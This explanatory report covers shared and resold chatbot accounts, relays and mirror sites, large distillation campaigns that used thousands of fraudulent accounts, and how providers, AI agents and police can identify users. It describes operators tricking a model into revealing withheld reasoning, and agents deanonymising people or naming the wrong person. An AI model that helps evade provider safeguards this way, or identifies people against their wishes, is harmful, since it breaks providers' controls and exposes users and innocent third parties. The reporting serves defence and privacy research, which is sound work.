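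### What the provider sees

Suppose Ruth's son does his homework on the Frank account. OpenAI receives his prompts under the same label as hers. It may notice a second device, but many people own both a phone and a laptop, so that doesn't prove there is a second person. Sharing is even harder to recognise in an office where everyone uses one login on the same network with similar computers. But an investigator who finds the household or office has only a few people to question.

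Team plans give each member a separate login under a subscription that one organisation pays for. Some people buy these plans and sell the seats to strangers. The provider can distinguish the members by their email addresses but cannot easily tell whether they work together. As the plan's administrator, the seller may be able to read the buyers' chats.

Other sellers register accounts, complete the phone check and sell the logins. The provider's sign-up records then describe the seller, while all activity after the sale is the buyer's.

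A mirror site is an unofficial website that gives visitors access to a chatbot through the operator's accounts. The operator's server passes each prompt to the chatbot and returns the answer. Visitors need no account, foreign phone number or foreign card. The provider sees the operator's servers and accounts, much as it sees DuckDuckGo's, but it has no contract with the operator that covers such use.

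Relay services forward requests from customers' programs through a pool of accounts, switching to another account when one reaches its limit. Some relays use subscriptions meant for one person, because a fixed monthly price can buy far more use than the same money spent on metered access.

| Arrangement | What the provider sees | Who could tell the users apart |
|---|---|---|
| Household or office login | One account on a few devices | The people who share it |
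| Resold team seats | Separate logins with one payer | The provider and the seller |
| Ready-made account | One account that moves to a new device and place | The seller, if the buyer left a name or paid traceably |
| Mirror site | The operator's accounts and servers | The operator, if it keeps records |
| Relay service | Many accounts, often with automated traffic | The operator, if it keeps records |
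| Stolen login | The victim's account on an unfamiliar device | The provider, in part, from its session records |

### Why people buy access

OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in China, Russia or Iran. Anthropic, citing national security, does not sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. Someone in Shanghai who wants to use Claude has to get past a location block, a phone check and possibly a live identity check, and has to pay by card. Russians also have trouble paying, because Visa and Mastercard suspended their operations in Russia in March 2022.

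*America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) summarises a profile of the Chinese market that Zilan Qian wrote for the newsletter ChinaTalk. To get customers past different obstacles, some businesses register accounts in bulk, some supply foreign phone numbers, and others let customers pay through Chinese payment systems. Relays known as "transfer stations" hide where requests come from. Their customers include professors, students, developers and hobbyists, as well as resellers who buy wholesale.

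These customers often pay less than people in countries where Claude is available. In July 2026, Uren put the discount at as much as 70 to 90%. Operators can charge so little partly because they collect the free credits that providers give to new accounts. They also divide a Max plan, one of Claude's more expensive subscriptions, among several customers. Some sell their customers' prompts and answers to companies that train models, or charge for an expensive model while serving a cheaper one.

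Splitting a subscription is profitable because many subscribers don't use all they pay for. If four people each need a quarter of a plan's allowance, they can share one plan and each pay a quarter of the price. The provider loses three subscriptions even if none of the four asks for anything harmful.

Resellers can also exploit regional prices by buying a subscription in a country where it is cheap and selling the login to someone in a richer one. In 机器之心's *突发：OpenAI开始大规模封号* (2026), a Chinese report on a wave of ChatGPT account closures in November, users listed accounts from Turkey, the Philippines and Egypt among those affected. OpenAI had not confirmed the pattern. Both the billing country and the name on an account resold this way are misleading to an investigator.

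Nobody seems to have measured the whole market, but *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) looked for relays in the published code of papers from two AI conferences held in 2024. Of 92 projects that used language models through an API, 21 relied on at least one relay that resold access without disclosing its source. A search for the same web addresses elsewhere found 17 such services in 187 papers by December 2025. Most of those papers' authors worked at institutions in places with restricted access, such as China. Ordinary chatbot users may behave differently.

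The operators are hard to identify. Individuals who gave no verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17 services, and only one service had a valid company registration. Four had closed before the paper was finished. Customers typically paid an individual through Alipay, WeChat or a dollar transfer. Alipay and WeChat generally check who their users are, so the Chinese police could probably identify both the operator and the customer, though an American court would find that much harder.

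### Ready-made and stolen accounts

*SecuritySnack* (2026), from the security company DomainTools, surveyed websites that claim to sell accounts. One shop offered accounts for ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok alongside dozens of other services. The survey gives separate prices for other kinds of account but not for the chatbot accounts.

| Account, August 2026 | Advertised price |
|---|---|
| Gmail, from one shop | From about $1.37 |
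| TikTok, from one shop | About $3.20 |
| X, newly created | $9 |
| X, older | $20 |
| Amazon cloud computing | $30 to $70 |

Older accounts cost more because platforms tend to trust them more. Some sellers create accounts and leave them unused for months before selling them, while others sell stolen accounts. DomainTools considers theft almost certain when a shop sells Reddit accounts with a high reputation, which normally takes years of participation to earn. A chatbot account has no public reputation, so an old one for sale could have come from either source.

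Sellers also offer accounts that have already passed an identity check. The TikTok shop sold accounts it described as verified under China's real-name rules. Uren says intermediaries in the Claude market first try fake documents. If those fail, agents travel to low-income countries and recruit people to complete the check in person, so tracing the account leads to those recruits.

When a login is stolen, the account records can identify someone who didn't agree to share or sell it. Suppose a thief steals the ChatGPT login of Daniel, a nurse in Leeds, and sells it to Ruth, who writes threats in the chats. OpenAI's records for the account contain Daniel's email address, his card payments and perhaps his passport check, and Ruth's threats appear in the same history as his questions about shift patterns. If OpenAI closes the account, Daniel loses his chats. If the police ask only who holds the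 account, they will question him.

The session records can correct this mistake, because Ruth's messages came from an unfamiliar device and, if she was at home and didn't hide her connection, from her household's network address. Daniel's chances of clearing himself depend on whether OpenAI kept those records and whether someone asks for them.

Guilty account holders can use the same possibility as an excuse. If Ruth had sent the threats from an account in her own name, she could have told the police that a thief must have used it. Records showing that the threats came from her usual laptop and connection would make that hard to believe, though they wouldn't rule out someone else in the house.

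DomainTools advises companies to ask for further proof of identity before changing an account's recovery email if the request comes immediately after a login from a new region on a completely different device. Someone who buys a new phone while abroad could trigger the same check, but could normally pass it.

### The distillation cases

The largest known pools of chatbot accounts served companies that wanted to copy the model through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. AI companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller and cheaper ones, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid competitors from distilling theirs.

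In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

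The companies reached Claude through commercial proxy services, whose networks Anthropic calls "hydra clusters". When Anthropic banned one account, a new one took its place. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. It mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers, which made the distillation harder to detect.

In June, Anthropic told US lawmakers that operators affiliated with Alibaba had used more than 25,000 accounts for 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. It called this the largest known attack of its kind.

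OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September, describes a campaign to extract a model's internal reasoning, which OpenAI withholds from users because it can help others reproduce the model's abilities. The operators tricked the model into writing the reasoning out. *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) reports that OpenAI saw a low level of activity on 1 July, and then 16,000 prompts from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July. The number of suspicious users had reached 15,000 by 28 July, when OpenAI stopped the campaign.

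Spreading requests over so many accounts can make each one look unremarkable.

| Campaign | Accounts or users | Exchanges or prompts | Average for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax, Moonshot and DeepSeek | About 24,000 | Over 16 million | About 670 |
| Alibaba, over 45 days | Over 25,000 | 28.8 million | About 1,150, or 26 a day |
| OpenAI's case, 24 and 25 July | 4,000 | 16,000 | 4 |

A student revising for an exam could send 26 messages in a day, and anyone might send four in two days, so a limit on messages per account would have missed much of this traffic. The averages hide large differences, however. Moonshot used only hundreds of accounts, with an average of more than 3,400 exchanges each. Anthropic says the pattern became clear when variations of one prompt arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

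Some of the people behind these accounts could evidently be traced, despite the false names and large pool of accounts. Anthropic says that it traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers through request metadata, the technical details attached to each request, and that Moonshot's metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff. It also used network addresses and information from other companies that had seen the same behaviour. However, these were long campaigns by a few well-known companies, and Anthropic had strong reasons to investigate them. A single evening's messages from Ruth would provide much less evidence.

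Outsiders can't fully check these attributions. Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accused, did not publish the metadata. OpenAI linked a "core cluster" of the July campaign to people working for Moonshot but, as Johnson notes, published no technical evidence. It was also unsure whether all the activity was related. The US government has sided with the providers. A White House memo in April, quoted by ASIS International, described "tens of thousands of proxy accounts", and the NSA, FBI and CISA warned of distillation attacks in September. China's Ministry of Commerce replied that the accusations had no factual or legal basis and that distillation is a common, neutral technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*.

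OpenAI now closes whole networks of linked accounts together, with totals ranging from several thousand to tens of thousands of accounts in a week, according to 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026). OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November, describes how the company investigates and disrupts coordinated campaigns. Closing a whole network makes sense when one operator controls every account. But if the network also carries ordinary customers' requests, a student in Shanghai may lose access because another customer was copying the model.

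### Attackers among the customers

Hackers also buy access from resellers. In *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, published on 24 November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September. It attributed the attackers' lower costs largely to widely available hacking software "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", as quoted by Martin (2026) in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*.

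The agency did not say how many attackers used resellers and how many used open models. An attacker who runs an open model on their own computer leaves no record with any provider. If the attacker buys access from a reseller, the prompts reach the provider's servers. The provider can refuse the prompts or close the account, but its records lead to the reseller. Investigators then need the reseller's logs, and the reseller may be an unnamed person in a country that won't cooperate.

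### What buyers risk

A mirror site's operator can read everything its visitors type. DuckDuckGo usually can too, but it has published promises about what it keeps, and anyone who thinks it has broken them knows whom to sue. Customers of an anonymous operator have no comparable protection. Some operators sell their logs to model makers, so a question about an illness could end up in another company's training data, along with any name the customer included.

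A seller who still controls the recovery email address of a ready-made account can read the buyer's chats or take the account back. The buyer would have difficulty complaining to the provider, which would want to know how they got the account.

Customers may not get the model they paid for. Zhang and colleagues tested three popular relays, each offering the same eight models, and compared them with the official services. To identify the model behind each offer, they sent it carefully chosen questions and measured how closely the answers resembled those of known models. Of the 24 offers, 11 failed this test. Another three matched the right model, but their answers differed noticeably from its usual ones.

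Two of the three relays sold access to GPT-5, then one of OpenAI's best models, but returned answers that looked more like those of GLM-4-9B, a small free model. But in four of the 11 failures, the closest match was a larger or newer model than the one advertised, so some mismatches may come from careless routing rather than fraud. The researchers tested the method on six set-ups of their own, where they knew the answer. It was right 96% of the time and wrongly flagged an honest service 3% of the time.

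Answers obtained through relays were sometimes much less accurate. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash got 83.8% of questions right on a test based on American medical licensing exams through Google's own service, but about 37% through the three relays. The researchers could not establish the cause. It may not have been a swapped model, because all three relays had matched Gemini 2.5 Flash in the identification test. A person who asks a relay about a drug dose cannot tell whether the official service would have given a different answer.

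A swap can be hard to notice in everyday use. One relay's GPT-4o mini behaved like Qwen2.5-7B, a small free model. On difficult science questions, the real GPT-4o mini scored 44.6% and the Qwen model 42.9%. A clear gap appeared only on competition mathematics, where they scored 14.4% and 3.3%.

The study covered relays that researchers use and examined only three of the 17 in depth, so its failure rate may not hold for mirror sites in general. But it complicates the question of who is responsible for an answer. If Ruth's threats came from a free model running on the operator's own server, OpenAI would have no record of them, even though the page she used said "ChatGPT".

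### Signs that an account is shared

To detect sharing, a provider can look for activity that would be difficult for one person, such as using an account in Berlin and Jakarta within the same hour, sending messages day and night for weeks, or sending far more than anyone could read. Each sign can have an innocent explanation. A VPN can make a user appear to be in another country, and an AI agent can work through the night, so constant activity is weaker evidence of sharing than it was when people typed every message themselves.

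Comparing accounts gives a provider more evidence. Anthropic noticed that DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent identical traffic patterns with coordinated timing. DomainTools suggests looking for groups of accounts created in sequence or on identical hardware, and for accounts that suddenly become busy after months of silence. These signs work well for finding resellers but are of little use for detecting a couple who share a login, though a provider loses little by leaving such a couple alone.

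Anthropic has also tightened its checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, the types it says people most often set up fraudulently. OpenAI strengthened its sign-up controls after the July campaign.

Both companies' consumer terms forbid sharing login details and make account holders responsible for whatever happens under their accounts. If Ruth's son broke the rules on the Frank account, OpenAI could close it without identifying which of them was typing. But a court deciding whether Ruth had threatened someone would need evidence that she wrote the messages.

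The rules for resellers are stricter. Providers' terms prohibit reselling API keys, according to Zhang and colleagues, and OpenAI warns that reselling access from an unsupported country may lead to suspension. 机器之心 reports that OpenAI's new usage policies, due to take effect on 20 November 2026, require intermediaries to get approval before they offer access to its models. An approved intermediary could still conceal its customers' names from OpenAI, but OpenAI would know which company to ask.

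### Closing an account with fifty users

Suppose an operator buys a chatbot subscription for $200 a month and charges 50 people $8 each to use it, for a monthly profit of $200. Ruth, one of the 50, asks the chatbot to write threatening messages, and the provider closes the account halfway through the month without a refund.

Ruth and the other 49 customers lose their saved chats and can't use the service until the operator replaces the account, even though the other 49 have done nothing harmful. Ruth can then return with everyone else, and the provider will have no record that she was ever there. If the operator instead keeps the money and disappears, each customer loses at most $8.

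The operator loses half a month's subscription, worth $100, plus the cost of setting up another account, say $5. If this happens once in three months, the operator's profit for those months falls from $600 to $495. Each new account costs $205 and brings in about $13.33 a day, so the operator recovers the cost in just over 15 days. To make the business unprofitable, the provider would typically have to close accounts before then. Anything that makes a replacement more expensive, such as OpenAI's limits on paid accounts per card and device, gives the provider more time to do so.

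The operator is also the only one who could shut Ruth out. The closure cost the operator $105, about 13 months of her $8 payments, so an operator who knew that her messages had caused it would have good reason to drop her. But if the provider closes every pooled account it finds, whatever the customers have written, dropping Ruth won't protect the next account, and the operator has no financial reason to check what anyone types.

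## Identifying people from what they write

A proxy or reseller can hide who sent a prompt, but it has to pass on the text. If Ruth uses a mirror site to write her threatening messages, OpenAI may see only the operator's account. But her prompt may mention the bakery in Hull that she and her former partner ran until he bought her out in May.

Chatbot users return to the same subjects, such as a programming project, an illness or a custody dispute, so someone who has one of their conversations can look for others like it. Most people also have habits of spelling, punctuation and phrasing that they rarely notice. Deleting names and addresses leaves nearly all of this in place.

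Ordinary details in a search history can be enough to identify someone. In 2006, AOL released a large collection of its users' searches with the names removed. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) discarded histories in which people had searched for their own names, then picked 40 that repeatedly mentioned the same places, jobs or interests. For ten of them, an AI agent with web access found a name that the researchers could corroborate from public records. Because the researchers chose histories rich in clues, this rate doesn't apply to AOL users in general. But a chat history probably reveals more than a search history, because people explain their situation to a chatbot in full sentences.

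### Comparing a prompt with old chats

A provider has an advantage over outsiders because it may hold years of signed-in chats to compare with an anonymous prompt. Pham and colleagues built a benchmark, PromptAnonBench, to measure how well this comparison works. They assume an "honest-but-curious" provider, which answers every prompt properly and does not tamper with its service, but tries to work out from the text alone who is using the proxy.

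The comparison relies on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model computes from texts so that similar texts get similar lists. The researchers used Google's Gemini Embedding 2, which produces 3,072 numbers for each conversation. A common way to compare two lists *a* and *b* is cosine similarity, *a*·*b* ÷ (|*a*| |*b*|). It equals 1 when the lists, treated as vectors, point in the same direction, and falls as the angle between them grows.

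Suppose each list had only two numbers. An anonymous prompt has the embedding (3, 4), one of Frank's old chats has (4, 3), and one of Daniel's has (5, 0). All three vectors have length 5. The prompt's similarity to Frank's chat is (3 × 4 + 4 × 3) ÷ (5 × 5) = 0.96, and its similarity to Daniel's is (3 × 5 + 4 × 0) ÷ (5 × 5) = 0.6. The provider would guess that Frank wrote the prompt. If even the best match were unconvincing, it would conclude that the author was a stranger, someone whose earlier chats it does not have.

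PromptAnonBench contains over 175,000 real conversations from two public collections. The researchers treated the most recent quarter of each collection as anonymous and gave the simulated provider some or all of the rest, as if everyone had switched to a proxy at the same moment.

| | WildChat | SWE-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Content | General chats with OpenAI's models | Programmers' sessions with coding agents, mainly Claude Code |
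| Conversations | 172,509 | 3,989 |
| Users | 25,357 | 146 |
| Average conversations per user | 7 | 27 |
| How the researchers told users apart | Scrambled IP address and browser details | GitHub username or project |
| Known users identified | Up to about 10% | About 50 to 75% |

The last row counts a known user as identified if the provider correctly attributed at least one of their conversations. The researchers set the threshold so that, for 10% of the strangers, the provider wrongly attributed at least one conversation to a known user. They call this a 10% false acceptance rate. At the same rate, random guessing identified at most about 5% of known SWE-Chat users and 1% of known WildChat users.

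Several differences probably explain the gap between the two collections. Programmers often work on one project for weeks, and the average SWE-Chat user had nearly four times as many conversations for the provider to learn from. The provider also had far fewer people to choose between in SWE-Chat. In WildChat, a person whose IP address changed counted as someone new, so some correct matches may have counted as errors.

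Only about 30 people in the SWE-Chat test were known to the provider, so each one moved the identification rate by about three percentage points. If the provider identified 18 of 30, or 60%, the true rate for similar programmers could plausibly be between 42% and 75%. The WildChat tests had roughly 500 to 1,500 known users, and WildChat is also more like ordinary chatbot use.

Older records were less useful, since people finish projects and take up new interests. When there was a time gap between the provider's records and the anonymous chats, the provider identified fewer people, though still far more than by chance. Giving the provider a longer history did not reliably help, because it also added more people whom the provider could mistake for the author.

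The researchers also tested whether the provider could group anonymous chats by author without naming anyone. They scored each grouping from 0 to 1, based on how many chats in a group had the same author and how many of that author's chats the group included. The best methods scored about 0.4 to 0.6, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for simple baselines. A provider might therefore be able to partly rebuild a person's history from sessions that are meant to be unlinkable, even if that person has never had an account. It could then profile people who want privacy, or notice someone splitting a harmful project across many sessions.

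### When most users are strangers

The effect of a 10% false acceptance rate depends on how many of the proxy's users the provider already knows. Suppose a proxy has 10,000 users and the provider has earlier chats from only 1,000 of them. At the WildChat rate, the provider correctly identifies 100 of those 1,000. It also wrongly matches 900 of the other 9,000 users to its own customers.

| Known users, out of 10,000 | Share of them identified | Correct matches | Strangers wrongly matched | Matches that are right, at best |
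|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 60% | 600 | 900 | 40% |
| 9,000 | 10% | 900 | 100 | 90% |

These shares are upper limits, because the provider may also mistake one known user for another. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, give a formula that includes this error. Precision, the share of matches that are right, is

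π*T* ÷ (π*T* + π*M* + (1 − π)*F*)

where π is the share of people whom the provider could in principle recognise, *T* is the share of those it identifies correctly, *M* is the share it matches to the wrong person, and *F* is the share of strangers it matches to anyone. The table assumes that *M* is zero.

The provider could require a closer match. For half of its matches in the first row to be correct, it would have to keep all 100 correct matches and wrongly match only 100 of the 9,000 strangers, or 1.1%. In practice, a stricter threshold usually loses some correct matches.

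### Finding a name on the open web

An investigator who has no access to the provider's old chats can have an AI agent search the web instead. Lermen and colleagues tested this on 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, whose profiles linked to their LinkedIn pages, so the researchers could check the agent's answers. A model summarised each person's posts, and the researchers removed names, usernames and other direct identifiers from the summary. An agent then searched the web for the person the summary described.

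The agent correctly named 226 people, a recall of 67%. It named the wrong person 25 times, for a precision of 90%, and gave no answer for most of the others. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

The paper's headline figure, up to 68% recall at 90% precision, comes from other tests, in which the software matched profiles within a fixed pool of candidates that always included the right one. In one test, the software used people's LinkedIn pages to look for their Hacker News accounts. At 90% precision, it found 68% of them in a pool of 1,000 accounts, but 55% in a pool of 89,000. An older matching method, first used on film ratings, found almost none.

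People who link their forum account to their LinkedIn page are not trying to hide, and may reveal more in their posts than people who are. Lermen and colleagues accept that this may inflate their recall, but argue that a careful attacker should make no more false matches when targeting people who have not linked their accounts.

The researchers also calculate that one version of their matching software would still find about 9% of the identifiable people at 90% precision, even if only one person in 10,000 had a match to find. By their own formula, this result, which seems to contradict the table above, requires the software to wrongly match only about one stranger in a million. They tested it on 5,000 strangers, far too few to establish an error rate that low.

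### The Anthropic Interviewer transcripts

Researchers have also tried to identify people who, unlike the Hacker News users, had not made their identities public. In December 2025, Anthropic published 1,250 interviews in which an AI asked professionals how they used AI at work. Anthropic had removed some identifying details, and the interviewer had told participants from the general workforce that nothing they shared would be "personally attributed" to them.

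Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, found that 24 of the 125 interviews with scientists mentioned published work. An agent with web search matched six of the 24 to particular publications. Some were theses, which have a single author, so the match points to one person. A match to a jointly written paper only narrows the search to its authors. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than 50 cents.

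No participant confirmed a match. Li checked the matches by comparing details in the interviews and publications, such as methods, timelines and team make-up. The agent had assigned equal confidence to a seventh match, which Li rejected because the project in the interview was probably still unpublished.

Later studies found more matches in the same collection. Lermen and colleagues ran their agent on 33 scientists and judged that it had correctly identified nine. It also named two whose published records contradicted their interviews. Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, tried all 1,250 interviews and found 43 matches, or 3.4%. They generally accepted a match only if the agent gave the same name in at least three of four runs. This removes lucky guesses, but an agent can make the same mistake in every run.

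Li told Anthropic about the problem a day after the release and suggested withdrawing the interviews. Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to let it publish the raw transcripts and called its redactions "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". It clarified the dataset description but had taken no further action by 8 January 2026.

Wen and Li had a model write 822 artificial interviews about real people who had given their names on Reddit, so the correct answers were known. The best agents correctly named about 48% of these people. Success depended heavily on the person's occupation. Counting only confident answers, the agents correctly named 51% of professors on average, but 6% of actors. A professor's university, research field and publications are easy to find online and together may fit only one person, while many actors share the same film credits.

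All 822 people had public web pages, so the result is weak evidence about people without them. Ruth's bakery might appear in a local newspaper or a company register, but an agent can't find it if it appears in neither.

### Recognising an author from a single text

The newest models can sometimes name an author without searching. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI*, gave models one text at a time, with no web access and no list of candidates. Claude Fable 5.2 did best, naming the reviewer for 55% of 15,136 anonymous reviews written in 2020 for ICML, a machine learning conference. The reviews and the reviewers' names had never been public. One of the researchers had helped run the conference, so he could check the answers against its records.

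Fable 5.2 gave the right username for recent Reddit comments 31% of the time. The rate was 69% for people who had posted more than 500 times in the same forum over the previous year, and 2% for people who had not posted there. The model recognises people whose writing it has probably seen in training. Someone like Ruth, who has published almost nothing, is at little risk of being identified this way.

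Text length also matters. In tests by Desai and colleagues, Fable 5.2 correctly identified who wrote 14% of stories under 500 words and 43% of those over 4,000. Half the WildChat conversations contain no more than 45 words from the user. The tests did not include chatbot prompts, so these rates may be much too high for prompts.

A list of suspects makes it easier to identify a writer. When the researchers gave Fable 5.2 the 3,672 names on the conference's public list of reviewers, its accuracy on a sample of 2,000 reviews rose from 55% to 76%. Police investigating threats against a businessman would probably start with a much shorter list.

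The messages he receives may contain little of Ruth's own style, because ChatGPT wrote them. The models Desai and colleagues tested named the right reviewer for only 1 to 4% of the published reviews that a detector had labelled AI-generated. Ruth's style would be in her prompts, which the police would have to get from the provider.

However, the messages could help the police work out which provider to ask. Fable 5.2 named the right company for 99.8% of the stories, news articles and opinion pieces that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI models had written. It did much worse with other companies' models, and attributed nearly all the texts by Moonshot's Kimi K3 to Claude. If Ruth had used Kimi, the police might have sent their request to Anthropic, which would have no record of her. A threat of two or three sentences would also give the model much less text to work with than a news article.

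### Why rewriting a prompt barely helps

A user or proxy can rewrite a prompt before sending it. Pham and colleagues tested two tools that do this. One gives every prompt the same formal style. The other, the Open Anonymity Project's scrubber, replaces names with placeholders and removes emojis, catchphrases and unusual capitals. Neither made much difference to how many users the provider could identify.

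The rewritten prompt must still ask the same question to get a useful answer, so its embedding stays close to that of the original. A user also counts as identified if the provider recognises any one of their conversations. If the provider has a 10% chance of recognising each of Ruth's 20 conversations, and the chances are independent, it will recognise at least one with a probability of 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. Rewriting that halved the chance for each conversation would only reduce this to 64%.

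The researchers also tried replacing words at random, which comes with a mathematical privacy guarantee. At the setting they chose, this made the conversations unintelligible, but the provider still identified about 40 to 50% of SWE-Chat users. Their own defence, PromptEmbad, adds a message at the end of a conversation, meant to make the conversation's embedding reflect a different subject. It made chats harder to group by author but hardly reduced the number of users identified, and a provider could learn to spot the extra message.

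Another approach is to change the facts that an agent could search for. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (Li, Wen and Li, 2026) introduced AURA, a system that first uses a model with web search to determine which kinds of detail could identify the speaker. It then uses other prompts to find and mask passages containing those details, write several possible replacements, and choose the version that reveals least. If versions tie, it chooses the one that keeps the most useful content.

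AURA was tested on 53 of the Anthropic interviews that an agent had already matched to a person or a small group. For each treatment, the table gives the lowest and highest number of interviews that any of three agents could still identify. The last column gives the share of useful information that survived, measured by facts about the speakers and what they said.

| Treatment | Interviews identified, out of 53 | Useful information kept |
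|---|---|---|
| Software that masks names and similar details | 26 to 40 | 96% |
| A simple request to a model to anonymise the text | 11 to 18 | 87% |
| An earlier AI anonymiser | 10 to 12 | 66% |
| AURA, main versions | 0 to 7 | 72 to 76% |
| Random word replacement, strongest setting | 0 | 0% |

AURA gives much better protection than masking names, but Li and colleagues designed it for interviews that someone wants to publish. A researcher can do without a quarter of the detail in an interview, but a person asking about a drug interaction may need every detail in the prompt. They also did not test AURA against a provider that keeps old chats and might match a new one to them by its subject alone.

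Giving false details can make a person harder to identify, but it has a similar drawback, since a chatbot user who lies about their age, job or symptoms may get bad advice. When Wen and Li replaced true facts in 143 of their artificial interviews with plausible false ones, the agents' average accuracy fell from 75% to 34%. Some agents detected the contradictions, treated them as transcription errors and still named the right person.

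Desai and colleagues found that paraphrasing hid some authors' identities much better than others'. It reduced Claude Opus 5.5's accuracy at identifying who wrote one set of private reviews from about 41% to 15%, but the model still named most of the fiction writers whose work was familiar to it.

AI companies could also train their models to refuse such requests. When Wen and Li told the agents not to identify anyone, average accuracy fell to 22%, the lowest of any defence they tried. But in 37% of the cases where an agent withheld the name, its searches had already found it. Refusals also don't protect users from the provider itself, which can compare embeddings without asking a chatbot.

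### What a match is worth

No provider is publicly known to match proxied prompts to its customers' accounts, and PromptAnonBench uses a simulated provider. But the necessary tools are already in use. Pham and colleagues note that Anthropic's Clio system combines summaries and embeddings of users' conversations, though it does so to find general patterns. In the distillation cases, Anthropic compared prompts to find coordinated accounts but used metadata to trace people.

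Company promises only partly limit such matching. A provider that deletes Duck.ai prompts as soon as it has answered them would have to do the matching before deleting them. OpenAI promises not to re-identify data from which it has removed identifying details, so the promise may not cover a prompt that arrived without such details.

Matching a prompt to old chats also identifies only an account. If OpenAI linked Ruth's proxied prompt to Frank, it would still have to trace Frank to Ruth. An agent searching the web could find her name directly, but only if enough information about her is public.

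The agents can also point to innocent people. Wen and Li looked at cases where the right name had appeared in an agent's search results but the agent settled on a different answer. In 82% of these cases, the agent named another specific person. Someone could also create a false match deliberately. Desai and colleagues asked Opus 5.5 to imitate Reddit users, then asked it who had written the results. For 74 of the 166 users whom it knew well and had recognised from their real comments, it attributed at least one imitation to the real user.

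A match is therefore a reason to look for other evidence, such as a connection record showing that Ruth's laptop was using the proxy at the right minute. Even the least reliable matches in the proxy example, of which one in ten is right, could be useful for this if checking them is discreet and takes little effort. A provider that closed those accounts without checking would punish nine innocent customers for each guilty one.

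## How an account is traced to a named person

On 28 February 2026, FBI Director Kash Patel's girlfriend received an anonymous email threatening her with an assault rifle. The sender had used Apple's Hide My Email, so she saw only a random address. In *Affidavit in Support of an Application for Search Warrants* (Leavitt, 2026), an FBI agent describes how Apple matched that address to a customer and supplied the name on the account. On 2 March, agents visited the man at his workplace in Massachusetts, where he admitted sending the email but denied intending any harm. A grand jury indicted him ten days later.

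The agents needed longer to find his home. Apple had an old postal address, and he gave them a street number that didn't exist. Leavitt eventually found a mailbox with the man's name on it, and another officer confirmed the flat by pretending to deliver food.

The FBI probably acted faster for its director's girlfriend than police would for a businessman in Hull. The case was also simple because one company held both the anonymous address and the name, whereas tracing a chatbot account usually takes requests to at least two companies.

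### Subpoenas, court orders and warrants

If Ruth lived in the United States and the police already knew the threats came from the Frank account, they would ask OpenAI for the account's details, then ask other companies who each detail belonged to.

| What the police want | Who has it | Usual US instrument | Why the request may fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name, contact details, payment details and login addresses for the account | OpenAI | Subpoena | The name is false, or Ruth never signed in |
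| Detailed logs of how she used it | OpenAI | Court order | OpenAI no longer has the logs |
| Prompts and answers | OpenAI | Search warrant | Ruth deleted them early enough |
| Owner of the email address | Email host | Subpoena | The host never checked the name |
| Owner of the phone number | Phone company | Subpoena | She bought a prepaid SIM with cash |
| Owner of the card | Payment processor, then bank | Subpoena | She used a prepaid card |
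| Customer using an IP address at a given time | Internet provider | Subpoena | She used a VPN, or the log has expired |

A prosecutor can issue a grand jury subpoena without asking a judge, as long as the records are relevant to the investigation. For a court order, the police must give a judge specific facts suggesting that the records are relevant and material. A warrant requires probable cause to believe that the search will find evidence of a crime. Police can also use a warrant to get anything they could get with a subpoena or court order, so if they have enough evidence, they may need to send OpenAI only one request.

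These rules come mainly from the Stored Communications Act, a 1986 law on when online services may disclose customer data. OpenAI's policy on government requests (2026) follows the same division and lets the company disclose chats only in response to a warrant or its equivalent.

The law gives its strongest protection to the contents of communications. In *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, Pfefferkorn (2026) argues that prompts qualify even though no human receives them, because courts have treated exchanges between a browser and a website as communications for over 20 years, and search queries as contents. Federal agents seem to agree, since they have obtained warrants to get users' prompts from both OpenAI and xAI. But Pfefferkorn acknowledges that the agent who applied for the OpenAI warrant may have copied the wording from a template for email warrants.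 xAI's policy is also less clear than OpenAI's, because it mentions subpoenas, court orders and warrants without specifying which one a request for chats requires.

In an emergency, the police can ask OpenAI to disclose data without any of these instruments. They must explain how the data would prevent a death or serious injury and why they don't have time to go to court. OpenAI then decides whether to disclose it.

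### Delays and dead ends

Investigators often can't ask an internet provider for a subscriber's name until the chatbot company has given them the IP addresses a user logged in from. If OpenAI took three weeks to supply those addresses and the internet provider took another three to look them up, the police would learn the subscriber's name six weeks after the first subpoena. US law doesn't make internet providers keep these records for any set period, so the provider might have deleted them before the second request arrives.

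The police can reduce this risk by sending each company a preservation request, which needs no court approval. OpenAI will then set the data aside for 90 days and extend that period once for another 90 days. The police still need a subpoena, order or warrant to see the data.

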